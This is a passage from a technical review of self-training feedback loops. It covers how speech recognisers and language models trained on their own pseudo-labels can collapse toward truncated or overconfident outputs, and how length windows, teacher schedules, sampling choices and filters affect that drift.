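Hsu and colleagues call this a "catastrophic feedback loop". They also describe the opposite error, in which a recogniser repeats a phrase and makes the transcript far too long. The language-model scores that amplify omissions tend to suppress this error, because every repetition lowers the transcript's total score. The looping transcript therefore gets little weight, and the student hardly learns from it.

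### The length window

Hsu and colleagues addressed this by removing transcripts of the wrong length before computing the weights. They estimated a reference length for each unlabelled recording and kept only the transcripts between 0.95 and 1.05 times that length. If the reference length is 40 tokens, only transcripts of 38 to 42 tokens are kept, and one that stops after 20 is discarded, however high its language-model score. The remaining transcripts are similar in length, so their language-model scores are a good guide to which is more plausible.

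The reference length was the length of the starting recogniser's own best transcript, so the method needs no human labels for the unlabelled recordings. Because the starting recogniser produced that transcript before self-training began, the window stays fixed even if the student begins stopping early and its beams change. A window based on the student's latest output would shrink along with the transcripts.

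The length estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. The usual reference lengths came from running the recogniser alone and taking the most probable token at each step. They led to a WER of 9.00% on the clean development set, compared with 8.99% for lengths from a beam search with a language model and 8.85% for the true lengths of the human transcripts. On the harder development set, which has noisier and more accented speech, the figures were 26.47%, 26.36% and 26.39%, in the same order.

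### Four schedules for updating the teacher

The main experiment varied how quickly the student's changes reached the labels. The starting recogniser had learned from 100 hours of transcribed speech, and it served as both the first teacher and the first version of the student. Another 360 hours had no transcripts. Hsu and colleagues then compared four schedules:

- **On-policy:** the student is its own teacher at every step.
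- **Always:** the student replaces the teacher every 1,000 steps.
- **If better:** every 1,000 steps, the student replaces the teacher only if it makes fewer character errors on validation recordings.
- **Never:** the starting recogniser remains the teacher throughout.

The "if better" schedule puts a trusted check into the loop, because counting character errors requires human transcripts of the validation recordings.

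The starting recogniser had a WER of 14.00% on the clean set and 37.02% on the harder set. After self-training, the WERs (in percent) were:

| Schedule | Clean, no window | Clean, window | Harder, no window | Harder, window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 26.65 | 9.50 | 59.07 | 28.29 |
| Always | 13.99 | 9.40 | 35.52 | 27.79 |
| If better | 11.42 | 9.20 | 31.56 | 27.42 |
| Never | 11.18 | 11.19 | 31.83 | 31.74 |

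With on-policy labelling and no window, self-training on the extra 360 hours nearly doubled the recogniser's error rate on clean speech. With the window, the same schedule cut the starting error rate by about a third.

The runs with a fixed teacher show that the original problem was small. Using the window to remove truncated transcripts changed the word error rate there by only 0.01 points on the clean set and 0.09 on the harder one, so a student could train on the starting recogniser's truncated transcripts without noticeable harm. Serious damage appeared only when the student's output fed back into its own labels.

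On-policy labelling worked well with the window, at 9.50%, so the collapse to 26.65% required both the feedback from frequent updating and the transcripts that the window removes.

The other two schedules fall in between. Replacing the teacher every 1,000 steps without a window left the recogniser's performance unchanged on clean speech and slightly better on the harder set. This was still frequent, allowing some 1,600 replacements over at least 1.6 million training steps. The check in the "if better" schedule prevented most of the harm, but without the window the updates gave no improvement over a fixed teacher on clean speech. Hsu and colleagues report one result per setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance.

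The on-policy recogniser got worse even though training used labelled recordings throughout. Training alternated between one batch with human transcripts, weighted 1, and four without, weighted 0.2 each. The human transcripts therefore carried more than half of the nominal weight, 1 against 0.8, and every fifth step trained the recogniser to put EOS in the right place. It still got worse, probably because it learned where to stop only on the labelled recordings, while the self-training loop trained it to stop early on the others.

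With the window in place, all three schedules for updating the teacher beat the fixed teacher, by about 1.7 to 2 points on clean speech and 3.5 to 4.3 points on the harder set. The feedback that had amplified truncation now improved the labels. In a longer run with 860 unlabelled hours, the teacher's WER fell from 14.81% to 7.37% on the cleaner 360 hours and from 29.03% to 13.00% on the noisier 500 hours.

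The best recogniser trained with the 360 unlabelled hours had an error rate of 9.21% on the clean test recordings, compared with 14.85% for the starting recogniser and 7.99% for one trained on human transcripts of all 460 hours. Hsu and colleagues also applied the method to about 60,000 hours of unlabelled audiobooks. They first removed the recordings for which the recogniser produced an empty transcript, which left 55,800 hours.

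### Starting from a weaker recogniser

The window was less effective when self-training began too early. Hsu and colleagues saved the starting recogniser at three stages of its initial training, when its character error rate was 13%, 20% and 38%. They then ran self-training from each stage, always with the window. On the clean set, the final WERs were:

| Schedule | Start at 13% | Start at 20% | Start at 38% |
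|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 9.50 | 10.17 | 20.20 |
| Always | 9.40 | 9.56 | 9.62 |
| If better | 9.20 | 9.26 | 9.43 |
| Never | 11.19 | 13.95 | 23.42 |

A weak start directly harms training with a fixed teacher, because the teacher's bad labels never improve. Replacing the teacher every 1,000 steps almost removed this disadvantage. On-policy labelling did not, and its word error rate on the harder set was 45.62%, compared with 27.51% for the "always" schedule.

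The reference lengths came from the same weak recogniser under every schedule, and two of the schedules recovered fully, so poor reference lengths can't be the whole explanation. Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to the instability of on-policy labelling, and found training much more stable when the teacher changed only every 1,000 steps. The on-policy recogniser still finished ahead of the one with a fixed teacher, so it improved only a little but did not go into the runaway collapse that occurred without the window.

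The best combination used the strongest recogniser as the first teacher and the weakest as the first student. It reached 9.00% on the clean set and 26.47% on the harder one with the "if better" schedule. It beat starting both from the strongest recogniser by only 0.2 points on clean speech and about 1 point on harder speech.

### Missing measurements

Hsu and colleagues report word and character error rates, but they don't report transcript lengths during training or separate missing words from wrong ones. The claim that the transcripts became shorter is therefore an inference, based mainly on the fact that a filter on length prevented the damage.

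The inference is good, but the window removes transcripts that are too long as well as those that are too short. A run with only the lower limit would have tested the explanation more directly. Truncation is a more likely cause than looping, because the language-model scores give looping transcripts so little weight. If all the additional errors were missing words, the on-policy recogniser was dropping about one word in eight on clean speech and more than one in five on the harder set. That would be a serious bias towards short transcripts, though far from empty output, which would have a WER of 100%.

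The experiment also doesn't isolate the language model's role. One comparison, using the "if better" schedule, gave all four transcripts equal weight instead of weighting them by language-model probabilities. The WER on clean speech was 12.09%, against 9.00% with the language model, so most of the method's benefit came from those probabilities. But no run tested equal weights under the conditions that failed, which were on-policy labelling and no window. If that run had failed too, the language model would have accelerated the loop without being necessary for it.

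### Collapse without a language model

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment exactly, but later work on speech comes close to the missing run. In *slimIPL*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained recognisers on their own most probable transcripts, without a language model. When the recogniser relabelled the data after every update, training could fail without warning and the transcripts became empty, so the change in length was observed directly.

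These recognisers used *connectionist temporal classification* (CTC), which has no EOS token. CTC assigns a letter or a "blank" to every short slice of the recording, then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. The transcript is empty when "blank" is the most probable label for every slice. A self-trained recogniser can therefore drift towards empty transcripts without a language model or an early EOS.

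With ten hours of transcribed speech, the recogniser that relabelled after every update failed, but with 100 hours it trained normally. It then reached a WER of 3.9% on clean development recordings, close to the 3.6% of a version that reused older labels. Hsu and colleagues' on-policy recogniser also had 100 hours of transcribed speech but still failed. This fits the idea that language-model scores strengthen the bias towards short transcripts, although the two recognisers differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion. Some of the failed runs later recovered.

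Starting self-training early was harmful here as well. With ten hours of transcribed speech, Likhomanenko and colleagues began self-training after 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 updates on the labelled data. The final word error rates on clean speech were 54.3%, 23.7% and 11.4% respectively, even though these runs reused older labels. With 100 hours, starting after 5,000 updates barely raised the error rate.

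Their experiment with telephone conversations shows that the loop can start from correct labels. Some of the unlabelled clips contained only silence, for which an empty transcript is correct. Towards the end of training, the recogniser produced empty pseudo-labels more and more often, and its training slowly destabilised. Removing the clips with empty transcripts solved the problem. Correct labels for silence had apparently made the recogniser more likely to output nothing for speech.

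### Language models in the loop without collapse

A language model doesn't always cause problems in this kind of loop. Xu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Pseudo-Labeling for Speech Recognition*, used one to produce new labels over up to 80 rounds without filtering them. With 100 hours of transcribed speech and 860 hours of untranscribed speech, the word error rate on the harder development set fell from 27.76% to 10.69%.

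Their method differs from local prior matching in the score that selects each label:

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \alpha \log p_{\text{LM}}(y) + \beta |y|$$

The recogniser's score remains in the sum, so a transcript that fits the recording badly can lose even if the language model gives it a high probability. The term $\beta |y|$ rewards length, and the researchers tuned both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on recordings with human transcripts. They also used a CTC recogniser, to avoid the instability of recognisers that generate text token by token, and refreshed the labels only once every ten passes through the data. Any of these differences could explain the better outcome, and the paper doesn't test how each one affects it.

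In these runs, the recogniser improved less without the language model. With neither the language model nor artificial distortion of the audio, the unlabelled speech brought no improvement.

A recogniser can learn more than a preference for short outputs from a language model. *Momentum Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Speech Recognition* (2021) notes that recognisers trained on labels produced with a language model's help tend to overfit to the text that the language model was trained on. If that text was novels, for instance, the recogniser might become too likely to transcribe speech as phrases common in novels.

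### Feedback from a large language model

The results so far date from 2016 to 2021, and both recognisers and language models have grown considerably since. A more recent relative of local prior matching uses a large language model to score the transcripts. Ling and Ye (2025), in *Customizing Speech Recognition Model with Large Language Model Feedback*, adapted a recogniser with 500 million parameters to new kinds of speech, such as food orders and voice commands. For each recording they sampled eight transcripts and gave each one the reward

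$$r(y) = \log p_{\text{LLM}}(y \mid c) + \lambda \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $c$ is a short description of the situation, such as an order at Starbucks, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the recogniser's own score. In the simplest version, the recogniser then trained on the transcript with the highest reward.

The reward adds up log-probabilities without correcting for length, so it should also favour short transcripts. Yet the paper reports no collapse, and the average word error rate over three test sets fell from 14.98% to about 12.5%, compared with 13.59% for ordinary self-training.

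The recogniser's score in the reward offers some protection, because it can count against a transcript that omits most of the speech, but it doesn't always do so. In Chorowski and Jaitly's 2016 example, the recogniser itself scored the first four words above the full sentence. Ling and Ye's training was also short, with three passes through the data, and two of the sets had only 300 recordings for adaptation. Two further versions of their method included a term that keeps the recogniser close to its original state, but all versions gave similar results, so the term was apparently not needed over such a short run. Ling and Ye don't report transcript lengths, and their results don't show what the same reward would do over hundreds of thousands of updates.

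### Long recordings in a 2026 system

The most recent evidence concerns recordings longer than any in the labelled data. In *Pay Attention to CTC*, Haliassos, Mira and Petridis (2026) examined USR, a recogniser that transcribes speech from sound, lip movements or both. It has a CTC part and a *decoder*, which writes the transcript token by token. Each part trains on labels from the corresponding part of a teacher model, which is a running average of recent versions of the student. The setup uses no separate language model.

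The longest labelled recording lasted about six seconds, while the unlabelled ones lasted up to 24. The decoder's error rate rose steeply on longer recordings, and more so for USR than for BRAVEn, a comparable recogniser without self-training. Haliassos and colleagues consider the self-training loop the likely cause. Decoders often produce truncated or repetitive transcripts for long inputs, and a student trained on these transcripts passes the errors back to its teacher. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two recognisers differ in other ways and USR made fewer errors than BRAVEn on two other collections of unfamiliar recordings.

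A more controlled test changed only how the teacher's decoder produced its labels. In the original method, the decoder generates a transcript from its own previous tokens until it predicts EOS. In the alternative, the CTC part transcribes the recording first, and the decoder then predicts each token given the preceding tokens of the CTC transcript. The decoder's label always has the same length as the CTC transcript, so an early EOS can't shorten it. With the alternative method, the WER on unfamiliar videos fell from 45.1% to 35.1%.

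When the student's decoder also learned from the CTC transcripts, the WER fell further, to 24.2%. The version with the highest WER, 52.3%, trained both parts of the student only on the decoder's labels. On test recordings similar to the labelled ones, that version had the lowest WER, 2.8%.

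## When training on its own outputs changes a model

With on-policy labelling and no length window, Hsu and colleagues' recogniser nearly doubled its error rate on clean speech. A model that trains on a fair sample of its own outputs doesn't change on average, so a recogniser that stops too early won't start stopping even earlier just because it learns from its own transcripts. A bias can grow only if something in the loop favours some outputs over others, or if the model trains on the same outputs more than once.

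### Why exact samples have no average effect

Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to output $y$. Training on $y$ with *cross-entropy*, the standard loss for this purpose, moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$, which raises the log-probability of $y$. If the model draws $y$ from its own distribution, the average of this direction over everything it could have drawn is zero:

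$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all of a model's outputs add up to 1, whatever its parameters are. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) concludes from this that self-training doesn't have to make a model more confident.

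For example, suppose a recogniser gives EOS a probability of 20% after the third word. One sample in five stops there, and training on it raises the network's score for EOS in proportion to 0.8, the gap between the target of 1 and the current probability. Training on each of the other four lowers the score in proportion to 0.2. On average the changes cancel, since 0.2 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.2.

The changes cancel whether or not 20% is correct. If speakers actually stop there in only 1% of recordings, the recogniser is seriously biased, but training on its own samples will on average leave that bias unchanged.

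The proof covers only the average of one update, while the samples still come from the current model. In practice, a batch may contain more early stops than expected, the optimiser rescales the gradient, and many systems train only a small set of added weights. Sumit and colleagues treat these as sources of noise. The proof therefore rules out a steady push in one direction, but the model can still change.

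Noise can still add up over many rounds. For example, a model could start with 5% short outputs and then, in each round, produce them at the same rate as in its last 100 samples. Averaged over many such models, the share of short outputs stays at 5%. But each model's share drifts until it reaches 0% or 100%, and then it stays there because the model has no examples of the other kind left to learn from. In the end, 95% of the models would produce no short outputs and 5% would produce only short ones. This drift removes variety, and rare outputs are the most likely to disappear, but being short does not in itself make an output more likely to survive.

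### How a selection step compounds

Self-training for speech rarely uses exact samples. The teacher usually takes the top transcript from a beam search, and in local prior matching a language model decides how much each transcript counts. Suppose a selection step makes each short output $r$ times as likely to become a training target as any other output, and the student learns to reproduce the selected mix exactly. If $s_t$ is the share of short outputs in round $t$, each round multiplies their odds by $r$:

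$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = r\,\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{s_n}{1-s_n} = r^n\,\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

In this invented example, 5% of the first teacher's outputs are short, which is odds of 1 to 19. The table shows the student's share of short outputs after each round.

| Round | $r = 2$, teacher updated | $r = 2$, teacher frozen | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% | 5% |
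| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 9.5% | 5% |

An $r$ of 2 is not extreme, since a system that draws two outputs for each input and keeps a short one if either is short would raise the share of short outputs from 5% to 9.75% in the first round.

When the teacher is frozen, every round starts from the same 5%, so the selection step doubles the odds only once. This is consistent with the speech results, where truncated transcripts did almost no harm as long as the original recogniser kept producing the labels.

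Even a much weaker preference makes short outputs the majority if the loop runs for long enough. This happens in round 31 with $r = 1.1$ and in round 296 with $r = 1.01$. On-policy labelling can involve hundreds of thousands of updates, although each one moves the model only part of the way towards the selected mix. If $r$ is below 1, the share of short outputs falls. With $r = 0.5$, it drops from 5% to about 0.2% in five rounds.

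In real systems $r$ isn't constant, because it depends on which outputs compete. Even its direction can be hard to guess. If short outputs make up only 5% of samples, picking the most common type of output would remove them, but picking the single most probable output may favour them, since one short output can be more probable than any individual long one.

### Sharpening without a filter

Sumit and colleagues tested a loop with no filter or reward. They used Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model, and 3,000 questions from two public question-answering datasets. In each of five rounds, the model answered every question in at most 32 tokens and then trained on its answers for two passes. The next round started from the updated model. They ran the loop with three random seeds and tested the models on 600 other questions, all multiple-choice.

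The model's accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the *entropy* of its answers, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over the possible next tokens, fell by 60% between the first set of answers and the fifth. Each round, the model put more probability on outputs it already favoured and kept only about 80% of its entropy. Accuracy also dropped from 86.7% to 80.0% on the 20% of test questions where the model was most confident.

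The loop departed from the conditions of the zero-gradient proof in two ways. First, it used *top-p sampling*, a common method that keeps the most probable next tokens until their combined probability reaches a limit, here 95%, and discards the rest. If one token has a probability of at least 95%, the sampler always picks it. This happened at 73% of steps for the starting model and 90% after five rounds, so the sampler discarded more of the distribution as the model sharpened.

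Top-p sampling is a selection step that works on tokens, and its effect on length can be the opposite of beam search's. If the next word has a probability of 97% and EOS has 2%, top-p sampling never stops at that point, so the student learns to stop there less than 2% of the time. Beam search ranks whole outputs by total probability, which can turn the same 2% into a preference for stopping. Sumit and colleagues measured confidence rather than length, so their experiment doesn't test this.

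The loop also trained on each answer twice. Suppose the model is equally likely to answer A or B and happens to write A. After the first pass, A might have a probability of 60%. A newly sampled answer would be B 40% of the time, and training on B would move the probabilities back toward 50%, but the second pass uses A again. By then A is no longer a sample from the current model, so the proof doesn't apply.

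Sumit and colleagues removed these departures separately and together:

| Version of the loop | Seeds | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-p sampling | 3 | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 1 | 85.6% |
| Two passes over a random half of the answers, top-p | 3 | 88.1% |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 3 | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | 1 | 100.3% |

The entropy stayed flat for all five sets of answers with one pass over exact samples, as the proof predicts. This result comes from a single seed.

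Sumit and colleagues conclude that training twice on each answer caused most of the sharpening and that top-p sampling caused the rest. The split is less clear, because a single pass also halves the number of updates. Two passes over half of the answers involve as many updates as one pass over all of them, and this recovered more than half of the difference. With the number of updates held equal, avoiding repetition added 6.3 percentage points, about the same as the 6.1 points from exact sampling. That comparison is also imperfect, because using half of the answers halves the number of repeats too.

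### What the remedies changed

The starting model was badly overconfident. Its average confidence was 96.3%, but its accuracy was 57.3%, so almost any method that made it less certain would have looked like an improvement. Sumit and colleagues therefore rescaled the starting model's confidence to match its accuracy, using a single number called a *temperature*, and applied the same temperature to the later models. The *drift* in the next table is the average confidence minus the accuracy after this correction, in percentage points, so a positive drift means overconfidence.

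They also measured the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The starting model scored 0.711.

| Method | Seeds | Entropy kept per round | Drift | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 3 | 79.5% | +4.9 | 0.704 |
| One pass | 3 | 94.4% | −1.7 | 0.727 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 3 | 83.3% | −1.9 | 0.714 |
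| Entropy bonus | 3 | 85.8% | 0.0 | 0.715 |
| Focal loss | 3 | 96.9% | −13.2 | 0.742 |
| Two exact samples per question | 3 | 90.2% | −6.9 | 0.742 |
| Half reference answers | 3 | 131.3% | −19.0 | 0.720 |
| Random half of the answers | 3 | 88.1% | −0.3 | 0.721 |
| More confident half of the answers | 1 | 83.0% | +4.6 | 0.725 |
| Four exact samples per question | 1 | 91.9% | −12.9 | 0.737 |
| A quarter reference answers | 1 | 116.2% | −13.9 | 0.730 |
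| Sampler matched to the model's entropy | 1 | 92.1% | −8.2 | 0.706 |
| Label smoothing | 1 | 159.6% | −19.3 | 0.699 |

*Truncated cross-entropy* skips tokens that the model already gives a probability above 90%, and an *entropy bonus* rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. Like the single pass, both kept confidence near its corrected starting level without clearly improving the AUROC.

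A *focal loss* gives a token less weight the more confident the model already is about it. Training with it improved the AUROC but left the model underconfident, and training on two exact samples per question had a similar but milder effect. With three seeds, Sumit and colleagues couldn't tell whether the focal loss did more than less training would have.

The standard defence against the collapse of self-trained models is to mix in reference answers, which are trusted labels from the datasets. When reference answers replaced half of the model's own answers, the model became less certain instead of more, and overshot until it was more underconfident than with any other method run with three seeds. Accuracy was 56.9%, so the trusted labels mostly changed the model's confidence and hardly changed its accuracy.

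Other single-seed variants mostly followed the same pattern. The drift was −20.0 points with a stronger focal loss, −19.6 with the ordinary focal loss and 5% reference answers, −9.4 with four samples per question and top-p sampling, and +0.6 with truncated cross-entropy at a 95% threshold. Exact sampling with two passes reduced the overconfidence only to +2.6. Exact sampling with one pass had kept entropy flat, but the model still became underconfident on the multiple-choice questions, at −7.3, so stable entropy on a model's own answers does not guarantee stable confidence elsewhere.

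Keeping the more confident half of the answers is the experiment's clearest example of a selection step. Compared with keeping a random half, it sharpened the model faster and made it overconfident. Sumit and colleagues present this as a warning rather than a finding, because they ran it with one seed and one selection rule. But the result fits the reweighting argument, because a confidence filter doesn't have the $r$ of 1 that a random filter has.

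Choosing a new temperature in each round repaired most of the drift without using labels. Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the model the same average entropy on the test questions as the corrected starting model. For the focal loss, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.147 to 0.094, compared with 0.091 for a temperature fitted on labels. The model also kept its advantage in AUROC. For every method except label smoothing, the gap was within 0.010 of the one achieved by fitting the temperature on labels. However, rescaling doesn't change which answer the model ranks first, so it can't restore an answer that self-training has moved down the ranking.

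The remedies were tested on only one small model, and many of the differences were only a few hundredths. The loop also had no outside signal, such as a check on whether answers were correct, that could have improved the model.

### Majority votes

Many methods for training language models without human labels add a preference of their own. In one common version, the model writes several solutions to a question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Solutions that reach this answer get a reward of 1 and the others 0, and training raises the probability of rewarded solutions. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, under certain assumptions, this drives the model towards always giving its initial majority answer (the most frequent one, even if it makes up less than half of the total).

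Their proof starts from a standard training objective, which maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, $\pi_k(y \mid x)$ the current probability of solution $y$ to question $x$, and $R(y)$ its reward, the best possible new model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every solution with the majority answer gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ over the rest. The odds of the majority answer therefore follow the same recurrence as the short outputs above, with $r = e^{1/\beta}$.

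The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same from round to round and that every update increases its probability. This probability then approaches 1 geometrically, meaning the total probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round. If every update reached the best possible model, this factor would be $e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 0.37 for $\beta = 1$.

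Real training takes small steps. If each update covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the best possible model, the factor is closer to

$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 1\%$, the remaining probability shrinks by only about 0.6% per update. The proof also requires $\eta$ to stay above some fixed minimum. The theorem assumes only that the probability rises with every update, and under that assumption it could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off at, say, 60%.

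He et al. checked the assumptions by training on four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 solutions per step. Each problem's majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% at the first step to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps.

It is less safe to assume that the majority answer is stable when there are fewer solutions. He and colleagues normally use eight, which they consider reasonably stable. But on one of these problems the majority answer started at 12.7% of solutions, so about a third of samples of eight would not include it at all. Another answer would then win the vote and get the reward. The assumption is much safer once one answer has a large lead.

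The proof holds even if the majority answer is wrong. The theorem also treats each question separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Experiments by He and colleagues show that training on one question can change the answer to another.

The vote doesn't directly favour short solutions. In the theorem's final state, solutions with the majority answer keep the relative probabilities they had at the start, whatever their length. Solution lengths can still change if short solutions reach the majority answer more or less often than long ones. For example, a solution that stops before giving a final answer gets no reward, so the vote would make such truncation rarer.

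### Learners that sample and learners that choose the most probable option

Cognitive scientists studied similar loops long before language models, to explain how languages change. In *iterated learning*, each learner hears sentences from the previous learner, works out which language they belong to, and produces sentences for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains in which every learner follows Bayes' rule. All learners start with the same *prior*, the probability they give to each possible language before hearing any sentences. After hearing sentences, they update the prior to a *posterior*.

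The outcome depends on how learners choose a language from their posteriors. If they sample, they choose a language with a posterior probability of 60% in 60% of cases, and the chain converges to the prior. Once the distribution of speakers' languages matches the prior, speakers produce the mix of sentences that the prior predicts, so the languages that learners sample from their posteriors match the prior again. The chain converges to the prior for any amount of data, as long as it can get from any language to any other.

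The chain converges to the prior because each learner starts afresh from it, so the influence of the first speaker's language gradually fades. A model that trains on exact samples of its own outputs continues from its current weights instead of returning to a prior, and on average it does not change.

Learners who always choose the most probable language exaggerate the prior. In Griffiths and Kalish's example there are two languages, and each learner hears one utterance. Half of the utterances fit both languages equally well, and 5% contain an error. If the prior favours the first language by 60% to 40%, the posterior after an ambiguous utterance is still 60% to 40%. A learner who samples from the posterior then picks the first language 60% of the time, while one who chooses the most probable language picks it every time.

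A maximising learner who hears a speaker of the second language switches to the first with a probability of 52.5%. This is 50% from ambiguous utterances plus 2.5% from errors. The reverse switch takes an error in an informative utterance, which has a probability of 2.5%. In the long run, the share of learners who speak the first language is

$$\frac{0.525}{0.525 + 0.025} \approx 95\%$$

With sampling, the share would be 60%.

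With maximising learners, the strength of the preference hardly affects the result. A prior of 51% would give the same 95%, because the learners would still choose the preferred language in every ambiguous case. The amount of ambiguity matters more. If only 10% of utterances fitted both languages, the share would fall to about 76%.

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths made a similar point in 2007, and it has become a standard contrast in the field. As *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* summarises it, samplers always converge to the prior, whereas maximisers can amplify weak biases. This applies to simple chains with one learner per generation, and mixed populations can behave differently. In chains of learners with different biases, the strongest biases tend to dominate.

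It's not obvious which kind of learner a neural network resembles. Beam search maximises, but over single outputs rather than whole languages. Griffiths and Kalish note that training a network by gradient descent can be interpreted as choosing the most probable hypothesis, which would make the network a maximiser even when it learns from sampled text. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, and that a chain of them can drift away from the true data instead of settling on a sensible prior.

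### Iterated learning with language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They argue that if each generation picks its most probable hypothesis and passes on data from it, the chain ends at a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. This is a stronger claim than Griffiths and Kalish's, whose maximising learners still speak the less favoured language 5% of the time. In Ren and colleagues' version, a filter between generations can rule out some hypotheses, and the chain then ends at a peak among those that remain.

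Ren and colleagues tested this on models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current ones. In one test, the models had to infer which objects switch on a light. They learned from examples in the prompt, and their weights didn't change. Ren and colleagues named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which biased the models towards rules in which the screen didn't switch on the light. When the examples gave only weak evidence, the models became certain of such a rule at five of the six bias strengths tested.

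The chain also lost information it had at the start. With one version of GPT-3.5, the final rules explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. The average rose to 7.0 when the model checked its own rules against the examples, and to 7.7 when an external program checked them.

Another test showed that a filter can reverse the direction of change. The models wrote acronyms and were biased towards common words, and each generation learned from the previous one's examples. Without a filter, between 44% and 98% of the final acronyms were common words, depending on the starting examples. When only uncommon acronyms could pass to the next generation, between 22% and 50% were. Ren and colleagues saw the same effect with length when they trained a model's weights on its own responses, ranked by another language model. The responses grew longer during training, and asking the ranking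 model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran a chain closer to the original theory. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models from 2023, on text from the previous generation, restarting from the original model each time. Changes could pass between generations only through the text, so restarting from the same model doesn't stop the loop if the training data still comes from the latest model.

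Over ten generations without a filter, sentences with similar meanings first became more consistent in structure and then less so. The consistency score, where 1 would be perfect agreement, peaked at 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the text didn't prevent the decline, but keeping the 70% that a larger model rated most informative and coherent did. The decline without a filter doesn't contradict the zero-gradient proof, because Guo and colleagues used top-p sampling and a temperature that favoured probable tokens, and trained on each text three times.

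A model's biases may also grow even if it is prevented from narrowing. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own text over several generations, and its sentence completions leaned increasingly to the political right. The lean kept growing even when they used measures that reduced the general loss of quality, and the two problems involved different sets of neurons.

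## Why a bias shared by all examples outgrows individual errors

Suppose a recogniser trains on its own transcripts of 1,000 recordings. In one recording it writes the surname "Okafor" as "oh cover", and in all of them it gives the end-of-sentence token (EOS) slightly too much probability. Only one recording trains the network to get the surname wrong, while all 1,000 train it to stop early. Because the network uses the same parameters for EOS each time, these small updates add up.

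The majority-vote theorem treats each question separately, so it leaves out a bias shared by all of them. It predicts that a model keeps its initial majority answer to each question, but models trained on their own labels can end up giving the same answer to every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this with a model in which many questions share one parameter.

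### Three votes on one question

Ding begins with a single yes-or-no question. The model answers "yes" with probability $p$, which depends on a number $z$ called the *logit*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 means a 50% chance of "yes", a logit of 0.5 means 62%, and negative logits favour "no". At each step the model draws three answers, and those that match the majority earn the reward.

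If all three answers are "yes", which has a probability of $p^3$, the update raises the logit in proportion to $1-p$. If all three are "no", with a probability of $(1-p)^3$, it lowers the logit in proportion to $p$. When the vote splits two to one, the updates towards "yes" and "no" cancel on average. The average change, or *drift*, is therefore

$$F(z) = p^3(1-p) - (1-p)^3p = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The drift is positive when $p$ is above 50% and negative when $p$ is below 50%, so the model becomes more certain of whichever answer it already favours. It is strongest at a probability of 79% (a logit of 1.317) and weakens beyond that, because a nearly certain model has little left to learn from its own votes.

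This peak matters once questions influence one another. A small push towards "yes" shifts the drift towards "yes" while $p$ is between 21% and 79%, and towards "no" outside that range.

### Many questions with one parameter in common

Ding then takes $N$ questions and gives question $i$ the logit

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ affects only question $i$, $v$ moves the answers to all questions in the same direction, and $\lambda$ is the strength of that shared effect. With a step size of $\eta$, the average change in each logit per update is

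$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average drift over all the questions. The first term comes from $u_i$. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each question supplies only $1/N$ of the training signal. The second term comes from $v$, which collects the signal from every question, so it doesn't shrink. The strength $\lambda$ appears squared because it determines both how much the questions move $v$ and how much $v$ moves their answers.

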